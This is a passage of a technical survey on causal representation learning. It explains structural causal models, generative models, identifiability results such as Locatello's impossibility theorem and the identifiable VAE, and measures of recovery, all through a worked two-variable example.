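# Causal representation learning: recovering causal latent variables for generative models and for robustness under distribution shift

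## Causal models, hidden variables and generative models

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images or gene-expression profiles, the hidden variables that produced the data and the causal relations among those variables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, observing that most work on causality starts with variables that somebody has already named and measured, such as smoking or blood pressure. A scan, by contrast, is a grid of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen to a patient if one intervened on a single pixel.

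A patient's age affects how the brain looks in a scan, and so does dementia, which becomes more common with age. The scanner also affects the image, since different devices produce systematically different images of the same patient, as the survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes for chest X-rays and mammograms. A single brain scan therefore combines the effects of at least three causes (age, disease and scanner).

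Suppose a hospital provides brain scans with no record of the patients' ages, their diagnoses or the machines used. Causal representation learning is the task of working out from the pixels that these three variables exist, what their values are for each scan, and that age influences the disease and not the reverse. Now suppose that every scan comes with labels for all three variables, and that a doctor has already drawn the causal arrows between them. The remaining task, called counterfactual generation from known variables, is to learn how the variables produce the image well enough to redraw a particular scan as it would look if the patient had been ten years older. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveys both fields and also separates them by access to labels.

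There is already a fair amount of medical work on counterfactual generation. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) modelled how brain MRI scans depend on age, sex, total brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain), and asked how a person's scan would change if one of these were different. *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals* (2024) adds diagnosis as a cause. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) treat the scanner as the cause to vary, and simulate how a mammogram from one device would have looked on another.

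Genomics is a more natural example of the unlabelled problem than radiology, where the patient's age is usually recorded. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2025) describe experiments that switch off or turn down chosen genes in many cells and then measure the expression of all the others. Genes whose expression rises and falls together may belong to one biological programme, and a causal graph over programmes would be more useful than one over individual genes. But no instrument measures these programmes, so the data contain no labels for them.

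In counterfactual generation, labels fix what each variable means, so the main danger is a wrong causal graph. Pawlowski and colleagues warn that any conclusion from their model depends on the assumed causal structure being correct. When a model has to learn the variables without labels, the variables themselves may be wrong.

### Structural causal models

Both tasks rest on the same formal object. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term:

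$$z_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, e_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The noise $e_i$ represents every influence on $z_i$ that the model leaves out. In the scan example, age has no parents, so it equals its noise term. Disease is a function of age and noise. If the hospital assigns scanners without regard to the patient, the scanner also equals its noise term. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so here it has a single arrow, from age to disease. The graph must not contain cycles, so one can simulate a patient by working through the equations in order, drawing an age, then a disease state given that age, then a scanner.

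The standard model also takes the noise terms to be independent of one another, and this is a substantive assumption. If some unrecorded factor, say poverty, affected both the disease and the choice of hospital, the noise in those two equations would be correlated, and the model would need poverty as a further variable. Where the assumption holds, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

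$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

For the scan, this is $p(\text{age})\,p(\text{disease} \mid \text{age})\,p(\text{scanner})$, where each factor is a causal mechanism. The same joint distribution can also be written as $p(\text{disease})\,p(\text{age} \mid \text{disease})\,p(\text{scanner})$. The choice between the two factorizations matters only when something changes.

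### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one or more of the model's equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new value or a new distribution. For example, inducing a disease in randomly chosen mice, regardless of age, is a perfect intervention on the disease. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, without necessarily removing that dependence, as when a diet slows the rise of disease risk with age.

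Papers differ in what they call a "perfect" intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve the term for interventions that fix a variable at a constant. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, let the new value be random, call the constant case a "do-intervention", and rank soft, perfect and do-interventions from most to least general. Moran and Aragam, and Komanduri and colleagues, also use "perfect" in the wider sense.

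Moran and Aragam work through a case with four variables, in which $z_1$ affects $z_2$, both affect $z_3$, and $z_3$ affects $z_4$. Fixing $z_2$ at a value $z_2^*$ gives

$$z_1 = e_1, \quad z_2 = z_2^*, \quad z_3 = -3z_1 + 3z_2^* + e_3, \quad z_4 = z_3 + e_4.$$

Only the second equation has changed. The variable $z_1$ still affects $z_3$ directly, but no longer through $z_2$. The fixed value of $z_2$ still has effects downstream, as far as $z_4$.

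This framework supports three levels of question, a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate them with heart failure. The first level concerns observation, such as how probable heart failure is in a patient with particular diagnostic measurements. Ordinary statistics can answer this from passively collected data. The second concerns intervention, such as how that probability would change if doctors persuaded patients to exercise regularly. Past correlations may mislead here, since people who exercise differ from people who don't in many other ways. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who had heart failure would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier. Answering this means changing one variable in an observed case while keeping the noise terms the same.

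Each level requires more information than the one below it. A joint distribution is enough to answer observational questions. Predicting the effects of interventions also requires the causal graph and the distribution of each variable given its parents in the graph. Counterfactuals require the equations themselves, because we have to infer this patient's noise values and then run the altered model with them. Many different equations can produce the same conditional distribution but may imply different outcomes for a given person.

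### From hidden variables to images

So far the equations concern ages and diseases, not pixels. The link is the mixing function, the unknown function $g$ that turns latent variables (unobserved variables that help to produce what is observed) into observations:

$$x = g(z).$$

Here $x$ might have a million coordinates and $z$ only a handful. Theorists usually assume that $g$ is injective, which means that two different settings of the latents never yield the same observation. This assumption would fail if two scanners produced identical images, and no method could then tell from a scan which one took it. Age, disease and scanner also don't determine every fold of a person's cortex, so either $z$ must contain further variables for individual anatomy or the equation needs a noise term. Pawlowski and colleagues use a noise term. In their model, the image is another variable with its own parents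 and noise, and the noise captures what is particular to that brain.

Nobody can write down $g$ for brain scans by hand, so researchers approximate it with a neural network inside a generative model, a model that learns to produce new data resembling its training data. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, appears most often in this literature. It has two networks and a fixed distribution $p(z)$ over the latents, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. The decoder runs in the same direction as the mixing function: it takes a latent vector and outputs a distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$. One would like to choose the decoder that makes the training images most probable, but computing $p(x)$ means integrating over every $z$ that might have produced $x$, and for a deep network that is intractable. Hence the encoder, which takes an image and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over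 the latents that may lie behind it. Training adjusts both networks to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation measures reconstruction, meaning how much probability the decoder gives to a scan when $z$ is drawn from the encoder's distribution for that scan. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. It penalises encodings that stray from the prior. Without that penalty, the encoder could map each training scan to its own distant region of the latent space. The decoder would then reconstruct the training scans very well but produce meaningless output from a $z$ drawn from the prior.

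The other common families differ mainly in how they get from noise to data. Normalizing flows transform a simple distribution with an invertible network that has as many latent dimensions as data dimensions, so the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of any $x$. Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated data from real data. They produce samples but no likelihoods. Diffusion models add noise to the data in many small steps and train a network to reverse them, so the network can turn pure noise into an image.

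A model can generate perfect brain scans without representing age and disease in separate latent coordinates. Suppose a VAE with two latents fits the scans perfectly, and by luck one coordinate tracks age while the other tracks the image contrast that the scanner produces. We can rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and add a first step to the decoder that rotates it back. Rotation doesn't change a standard Gaussian, so the prior stays the same, and every image keeps exactly the probability it had before. But each coordinate is now an equal mix of age and contrast, and we can't use the likelihood to choose between the two models.

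Moran and Aragam show the same thing for classical factor analysis, where a matrix takes the place of the decoder, and use it to draw a general distinction between generation and understanding. Researchers judge generation by comparing the model's distribution over $x$ with the true one, without considering the latents. Komanduri and colleagues make the corresponding point about VAEs, that in general only the learned distribution over $x$ is meaningful, with no such guarantee for the learned prior and encoder. The question of identifiability is whether some richer kind of data would determine the latents up to a stated ambiguity.

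A standard Gaussian prior also causes a problem for causal variables, because it makes the latent coordinates independent. Age and dementia are correlated because one influences the other, so a VAE with that prior cannot both fit the data perfectly and put age on one axis and dementia on another. Much of the earlier work on "disentangled" representations likewise looked for independent factors. Squires and colleagues object that people routinely distinguish things that occur together, such as the sink and the mirror in a picture of a bathroom. They propose instead the criterion that one can intervene on each variable separately.

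### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Passive data may not be enough to identify the latent variables, so Schölkopf and colleagues propose using how causal systems change. They start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that separate modules generate a system's variables. Changing one module leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the rest.

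Their example uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. The correlation between the two differs between Austria and Switzerland because the stations stand at different heights, but the physical effect of altitude on temperature should be nearly the same in both countries. In the causal factorisation, $p(\text{altitude})\,p(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$, the second factor therefore carries over from Austria to Switzerland. The reverse factorisation, $p(\text{temperature})\,p(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$, has no such stable factor.

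Note that it is the mechanisms that are independent here. Altitude and temperature remain thoroughly correlated, just as age and dementia do.

Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle: a small change in the distribution usually affects only a few of the causal factors. The same change can affect far more of the pixels. When a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, one mechanism changes and the patients' ages and diseases stay the same, but nearly every pixel value shifts. A representation in which the change is small and local is therefore a better candidate for the causal one, and a learner can use this as a training objective when it has no labels.

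Much of this is assumption. It follows from the factorisation that a change in the joint distribution must change at least one factor, but the claim that only a few factors change is an empirical assumption, which Schölkopf and colleagues qualify with "tend to" and "usually". The claim that mechanisms don't influence each other is already implicit in the definition of an intervention, as Moran and Aragam point out, since editing one equation predicts nothing useful if the others change in response. Shifts that are not sparse are easy to imagine. A model that moves from a city hospital to a rural one may face older patients, a different scanner and different referral habits all at once. The hypothesis is also hard to check where it would be most useful, because counting how many mechanisms have changed requires the variables that one is trying to find.

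The architecture for causal representation learning looks like an autoencoder with a causal model in the middle. An encoder maps the image to noise terms, structural equations turn these into causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. The whole chain is trained to reproduce its input. When the graph is unknown, the equations and the decoder can merge into a single network, where the causal structure is no longer explicit. Schölkopf and colleagues don't expect full recovery of the causal variables in most cases. They say that which variables a method can extract, and how finely it divides them, depends on the shifts, interventions and other signals in the data. Whether a model built on such variables performs better at a new hospital has to be tested separately.

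### A two-variable example

A model small enough to compute by hand makes the problem of recovery precise. It has two latents,

$$z_1 = e_1, \qquad z_2 = 2z_1 + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent Gaussian noises with mean 0 and variance 1. One may think of $z_1$ as age and $z_2$ as the severity of a disease, in suitable units. The causal graph is a single arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$. An observer sees neither variable, only the two mixtures

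$$x_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2.$$

This is a small instance of the model that Squires and colleagues study, in which the latents obey linear equations and a matrix maps them to the observations. Real mixing functions are far from linear. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) acknowledges that even a linear Gaussian model of the latents alone is restrictive, but describes it as a reasonable approximation in many settings.

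Anyone who knew the mixing could undo it at once, since $z_2 = x_2$ and $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$. The observer doesn't know it, and has only the distribution of $x$. Substituting the noise terms gives $x_1 = 3e_1 + e_2$ and $x_2 = 2e_1 + e_2$. The variance of $x_1$ is therefore $9 + 1 = 10$, the variance of $x_2$ is $4 + 1 = 5$, and their covariance is $6 + 1 = 7$. Since $x$ is Gaussian with mean zero, these numbers describe its distribution completely. The determinant of the covariance matrix is $10 \cdot 5 - 7 \cdot 7 = 1$, which keeps the inverse (the precision matrix, in statistical usage) in whole numbers too:

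$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 7 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -7 \\ -7 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

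## When hidden variables can be recovered, and why observation alone is not enough

In the two-variable example, the covariance matrix of $x$ is all that the observer has to go on, and the true model, in which $z_1$ causes $z_2$, is not the only one that produces it. Consider the combinations

$$u_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad u_2 = -2x_1 + 3x_2.$$

Substituting $x_1 = 3e_1 + e_2$ and $x_2 = 2e_1 + e_2$ gives $u_1 = e_1$ and $u_2 = e_2$, which are independent and have variance 1. The observer could therefore conclude that two unrelated causes produce the data through the mixing $x_1 = 3u_1 + u_2$ and $x_2 = 2u_1 + u_2$. This model has no causal arrow between $u_1$ and $u_2$, and it fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

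Rotating $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 45 degrees gives yet another model. Its latents are $v_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and its mixing is

$$x_1 = \sqrt{2}\,v_1 + 2\sqrt{2}\,v_2, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_1 + 3v_2).$$

The variances are again $2 + 8 = 10$ and $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, and the covariance is $1 + 6 = 7$. Every other angle gives the same three values.

Even an observer who knew the mixing couldn't tell which latent variable causes the other. Since $z_2$ has variance 5 and its covariance with $z_1$ is 2, we can write $z_1 = 0.4\,z_2 + e'$, where $e'$ is independent of $z_2$ and has variance 0.2. The joint distribution is the same as before, but in this model the disease causes age. Moran and Aragam separate statistical identifiability, which concerns the mixing function and the distribution of the latents, from causal identifiability, which concerns the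 graph. Neither implies the other. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe both the free rotation and the undetermined direction as old problems of linear Gaussian models.

The models do predict different experimental results. If the second latent is held at 0, the true model predicts that $x_2$ is 0 for every patient, while the model with independent causes predicts that $x_2 = 2u_1$ still varies, with variance 4. Passive data contain no such experiment, which is why much of the field relies on interventions.

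### A formal definition

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, give a definition that covers all these cases. A model is a pair $(g, p)$ of a mixing function and a latent distribution. Write $g_*p$ for the distribution of $x$ that results from drawing $z$ from $p$ and applying $g$. Choose a class $\mathcal{M}$ of models and an equivalence relation $\sim$ that states which differences one is willing to ignore. The class is identifiable up to $\sim$ if, for all pairs in $\mathcal{M}$,

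$$g_*p = \tilde g_*\tilde p \quad \Longrightarrow \quad (g, p) \sim (\tilde g, \tilde p).$$

In words, any two models in the class that produce the same data differ only in ways that one has agreed to ignore.

A theorem of this kind must rule out other models that produce the same data. For any invertible map $m$ on the latents, we can write $x = g(m^{-1}(m(z)))$, which is a model with latents $m(z)$ and mixing function $g \circ m^{-1}$. If the new latents and mixing function still satisfy the assumptions of the class, no amount of data on $x$ can exclude them. Moran and Aragam call such an $m$ an indeterminacy transformation. It is easy to eliminate these transformations with heavy restrictions, but hard to do so while keeping the class flexible enough for real data.

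The definition compares exact distributions, so it assumes unlimited data. It also helps only if the true model belongs to the class. An identifiability theorem therefore does not establish how many scans a hospital would need, or what a method returns when its assumptions are false. A separate, smaller literature covers finite samples.

### How much ambiguity is tolerable

A fairly weak guarantee is recovery up to a linear map, $\hat z = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible. Each learned coordinate may then mix age, disease and scanner. This hardly matters for prediction, because a linear regression on $\hat z$ can compensate for $A$ and do as well as one on the true latents. But a user who changes one coordinate may change all three causes at once.

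Block recovery separates groups of latents from one another without separating the members of a group. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write it as

$$\hat z_{B_k} = \Psi_k\big(z_{B_{\pi(k)}}\big),$$

where the $B_k$ are the groups, $\pi$ reorders them, and each $\Psi_k$ is invertible. If age and disease form one block and the scanner another, a user can change the scanner and keep the patient as he was, but can't change his age without risking a change in his disease. Blocks are also the natural target when a causal variable is itself a vector. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) settles for an invertible map of each vector on those grounds, noting that recovery of the single components generally requires further assumptions. Strictly, linear and block recovery are not comparable, since a linear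 map can mix everything while a block map can be badly nonlinear within a group. For someone who wants to intervene, blocks are usually worth more.

The strongest guarantee in common use is recovery up to permutation and rescaling, where each learned coordinate depends on a single true latent:

$$\hat z_j = \psi_j\big(z_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

Each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one variable, so a user can alter one factor alone. Komanduri and colleagues give such isolated interventions as a reason to want identifiability. The user still doesn't know which coordinate is age or how its units relate to years, but a few labelled scans would be enough to determine both. Predicting what ageing does to the disease also requires the causal graph.

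We can hardly recover more than this without further assumptions. The numbering of the latents is arbitrary. Gresele and colleagues point out that a search for independent sources cannot determine their scale, because if two sources are independent, any function of one is independent of any function of the other.

### Independent sources and nonlinear mixing

The older field of independent component analysis (ICA) studies the case in which the latents, called sources, are independent. Its standard example is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones record different mixtures of their voices. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to permutation and constant rescaling. This is because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables generally makes them dependent, so wrong rotations can be detected. Identifiability fails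 with two Gaussian sources. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a case with any number of latents in which rotating just two independent Gaussians of equal variance yields a false solution.

Non-Gaussian sources can make the hidden variables recoverable when the mixing is linear, but they are not enough when it is nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Two ways of constructing false solutions have become standard.

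The Darmois construction builds independent latents out of any data whatever. For two observed variables, define

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Here $y_1$ is the percentile of $x_1$ in the whole data set, and $y_2$ is the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so $y_2$ has the same distribution for every value of $x_1$, which makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ independent. With more variables, each one is replaced by its percentile among cases that share all the earlier ones. The map from $x$ to $y$ is invertible, and its inverse is a mixing function that turns independent uniform latents into exactly the observed data.

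In the two-variable example, $x_1$ has variance 10, and given $x_1$ the other variable has mean $0.7x_1$ and variance $5 - 49/10 = 0.1$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{10}}\right), \qquad y_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2 - 0.7x_1}{\sqrt{0.1}}\right).$$

The first "hidden cause" is just $x_1$, the sum of age and disease, on a new scale. Starting from $x_2$ instead gives a different pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the general situation absurd, because any observed variable could count as a source if independence were the only test. Applied to scans, with as many latents as pixels, the construction could return the brightness of one corner pixel as a hidden cause. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction returns independent components even if the true sources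 were dependent, so finding such components is not evidence that the sources were independent.

The other construction starts from a correct solution and spoils it. Suppose the true sources are independent with cumulative distribution functions $F_1, \dots, F_n$. Apply to each source its own $F_i$, which makes it uniform, and then $\Phi^{-1}$, which makes it standard Gaussian. Rotate the resulting vector. Then undo the two earlier steps. The whole map is

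$$a = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ R \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F,$$

where $R$ is the rotation and the other functions act on each coordinate separately. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of a standard Gaussian vector, so the new sources have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, and the mixing function $g \circ a^{-1}$ turns them into exactly the same data.

For example, take two sources that are uniform between 0 and 1, and a rotation of 45 degrees. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ stays where it is, because both coordinates map to 0 on the Gaussian scale. The point $(0.9, 0.5)$ becomes $(1.28, 0)$ on that scale, then $(0.91, 0.91)$ after the rotation, and finally about $(0.82, 0.82)$ when mapped back. Raising only the first source from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore changes both new coordinates. According to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), maps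 that mix the coordinates and preserve the distribution exist for any smooth density, so the problem does not depend on the Gaussian step.

### The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues

These facts had been known for about two decades when machine learning researchers began to train VAEs to find "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's shape, size or colour. The usual method was to add a penalty that pushed the latents towards independence. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can't work in general.

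Their theorem states that, for any latent distribution with a density and at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps $f$ leave the distribution unchanged while making every coordinate of $f(z)$ depend on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. The proof uses the construction just described, with $R$ replaced by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. If a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of $z$, the same data could equally have come from a model with latents $f(z)$, and the representation is completely entangled relative to those latents. A method that uses only $x$ can't distinguish the two models.

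The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement might still succeed in practice if real data have structure that the methods happen to exploit. To test this, they trained six VAE variants on seven sets of simple images, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each variant, for a total of more than 12,000 models. They scored the models on six published measures of disentanglement.

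The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one, and neither the reconstruction error nor the likelihood bound reliably indicated which runs were lucky. Reusing settings that had worked elsewhere helped little. When both the data set and the measure changed, a transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials.

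The penalties made latents sampled from the encoder less correlated. However, researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the means became more dependent as the penalty grew. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer examples, although Locatello and colleagues concede that models that rarely disentangle anything are a poor test of what disentanglement is good for. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

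Few people in this field still expect independence alone to be enough to recover the hidden factors. Moran and Aragam describe a shift since the study towards definitions based on identifiability, in which "disentangled" means that the factors are recovered up to permutation and rescaling, whether or not they are independent. To recover them, later methods use labels, interventions, paired observations or restrictions on the mixing function.

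### When one factor causes another

Disentanglement in the older sense means finding independent factors, whereas causal representation learning allows the factors to influence one another. In the two-variable example, age and disease have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, so no method that requires independent latents can recover age and disease themselves.

It is worth seeing what such a method would return at its best. Suppose the noise terms were non-Gaussian, so that linear ICA applied. It would recover $e_1$ and $e_2$ up to order and scale. The first is age. The second is $z_2 - 2z_1$, which is how much worse the disease is than one would expect at that age. This may be a useful quantity, but it is not the disease. ICA would also recover the matrix that takes the noise to the observations, and here that matrix is a product:

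$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand factor contains the causal effect of age on disease, and the left-hand factor is the mixing. The observer gets only the product, and any causal effect, including zero, can produce it if the mixing is adjusted to match. Non-Gaussian noise can identify the causal direction between two observed variables, but not between two hidden ones.

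The example of age and dementia showed that a VAE's independent prior conflicts with correlated causes. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves under mild conditions that, when causes are correlated, a model with such a prior can match the true distribution of $x$ only if its latents are entangled. In the paper's example of foot length and body height, a disentangled model would generate tall people with tiny feet as readily as any others. It would therefore fit the data worse than an entangled model, whereas with independent factors it would fit at least as well.

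Träuble and colleagues also measured the effect, in a study of 4,260 models. They sampled standard sets of synthetic images so that one pair of factors was correlated, such as object size and viewing angle. They then trained the same six kinds of VAE and scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the latent space. With the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38 on average, against a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was smaller in the other two image sets in that comparison (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16).

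Inspecting the models showed that one latent typically followed the correlation, with size and angle increasing together, while another captured the small deviations from it. Using labels for 100 images to realign these two latents after training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. One of the entangled models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, which is evidence that generalising doesn't require disentanglement.

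### Measures of recovery

Researchers can check recovery only where they know the true latents, usually because they simulated the data. Three measures are common. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) takes the absolute correlation between each true and each learned latent, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages over the matched pairs. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in the true latents that a regression on all the learned latents explains. The structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one.

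Suppose a method applied to the two-variable example returns the noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ and a graph with no arrow. The correlation of $z_1$ with $e_1$ is 1, and that of $z_2$ with $e_2$ is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The opposite matching gives correlations of 0 and 0.89, which have a lower mean, so the MCC is $(1 + 0.45)/2 \approx 0.72$. The $R^2$ is 1, because both true latents are exact linear functions of the noise terms. One arrow is missing, so the structural Hamming distance is 1. The method kept all the information about the latents but did not separate them, which lowers the MCC but not the $R^2$.

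Suppose a method returns the raw observations as its latents and guesses that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. The correlation between $z_1$ and $x_1$ is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, and $x_2$ is identical to $z_2$. The MCC is therefore 0.97, the $R^2$ is 1 and the structural Hamming distance is 0. These scores are nearly perfect, but raising the method's second latent by 1 while holding the first fixed raises $z_2$ by 1 and lowers $z_1$ by 1, so the patient becomes sicker and younger. The MCC is high mainly because the true latents are strongly correlated, so a blend of the two correlates strongly with both. When the latents are causally related, an MCC means little unless it is compared with that of a trivial baseline.

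The MCC can also be too low. If a method returns the cube of a standard Gaussian latent, it has recovered that latent perfectly up to a nonlinear rescaling, yet the Pearson correlation between the two is $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$. Their rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, is 1.

Averaging also hides failures confined to a few latents. With ten latents, a method that recovers nine perfectly and returns noise for the tenth has an MCC of about 0.9, even if the tenth is the one that matters. Träuble and colleagues found a similar problem with the standard disentanglement scores, which did not reveal the entangled pair when computed over all factors together. They detected the entanglement by inspecting individual models and by scoring the factors two at a time.

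## Recovery from observational data with labels or structural assumptions

A hospital that only collects scans can't run the experiments that would distinguish between the competing models in the two-variable example. But it usually knows which site each scan came from and may have diagnoses on file, and a researcher may be willing to assume something about how the hidden variables affect the measurements. Each of these rules out some false solutions if a further assumption holds, so it matters whether a user could check that assumption.

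### A second observed variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proposed the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It needs a further observation $u$ alongside each $x$, such as the site, the time of recording or a noisy class label. The model then replaces the fixed prior $p(z)$ with one that depends on $u$:

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

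The product means that the latents are independent given $u$. The $T_{ij}$ are summary statistics of each latent ($z_i$ and $z_i^2$ for a Gaussian), the $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ are parameters that change with $u$, $Q_i$ is a fixed base function, and $Z_i$ is a normalising constant. The mixing function stays the same for every $u$. Training works as in an ordinary VAE, except that the encoder also receives $u$.

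Assuming that the latents are independent given the site can rule out rotated solutions when the latent variances differ between sites. Suppose there are two Gaussian latents that are independent at each of two sites. At the first site both have variance 1, so rotating them by 45 degrees leaves their joint distribution unchanged. At the second site their variances are 4 and 1, so the rotated latents have covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ and violate the independence assumption.

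The general proof compares log-densities. If there is no observation noise, then for any two values $u$ and $u_0$,

$$\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x \mid u_0) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\big(\lambda_{ij}(u) - \lambda_{ij}(u_0)\big) + \text{const}.$$

The term containing the unknown mixing function is the same for both values of $u$, so it cancels in the difference. Any other model of the same data must give the same differences. With $nk + 1$ values of $u$ whose parameter differences form an invertible matrix, one can therefore solve for the statistics and obtain $T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$, where the tildes mark the other model. Three latents with varying means and variances ($n = 3$, $k = 2$) would need at least seven sites.

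That is recovery up to a linear map of the statistics. Khemakhem and colleagues reduce $A$ to a permutation, under mild smoothness conditions, when each latent has either two or more statistics or a single non-monotonic one such as $z_i^2$. The reduction fails for Gaussian latents whose means alone change. Rescaling can set their variances to 1 at every site, so a rotation keeps them independent everywhere and only rotates their means. Data from sites that differ only in average age and average image contrast therefore can't separate the two latents, however many sites there are.

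In simulations built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed. A corrigendum withdraws the published claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error. The experiments still suggest that recovery from discrete observations is possible, but the theorem does not guarantee it for data such as raw gene-expression counts.

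The more basic difficulty is that assuming the latents are independent given $u$ rules out most causal relations among them. Older patients have more disease at every site, so age and disease remain dependent given the site. Recording each patient's exact age as $u$ would remove the dependence, but then age would not be a hidden variable.

Suppose the sites change the distributions of $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the two-variable example, while the effect of age on disease stays at 2. An iVAE can fit these data perfectly with the noise terms as its latents, so it gets no closer to the disease itself than linear ICA did. The noise terms alone are not enough to recover hidden causal variables, but they are useful when the causal variables are observed. To infer the direction of influence between brain regions, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered the noise terms from brain-imaging signals and tested which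 signals were independent of which noise terms.

A user can check some of these assumptions. In principle, they can tell whether $u$ varies the latents enough by counting the linearly independent log-density differences, though these are hard to estimate for images. If no model with a shared mixing function and independent latents fits every site, the independence assumption is false. A good fit is much less informative, since the model with $e_1$ and $e_2$ fits perfectly even though age causes disease.

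### Causal effects that vary with context

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, start from this failure, which they call transitivity: the mixing function can absorb a causal arrow between two latents. Their remedy is to let the strength of the arrow vary. The latents follow

$$z_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{pa}_i} \lambda_{ji}(u)\,z_j + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\beta_{i1}(u),\, \beta_{i2}(u)\big),$$

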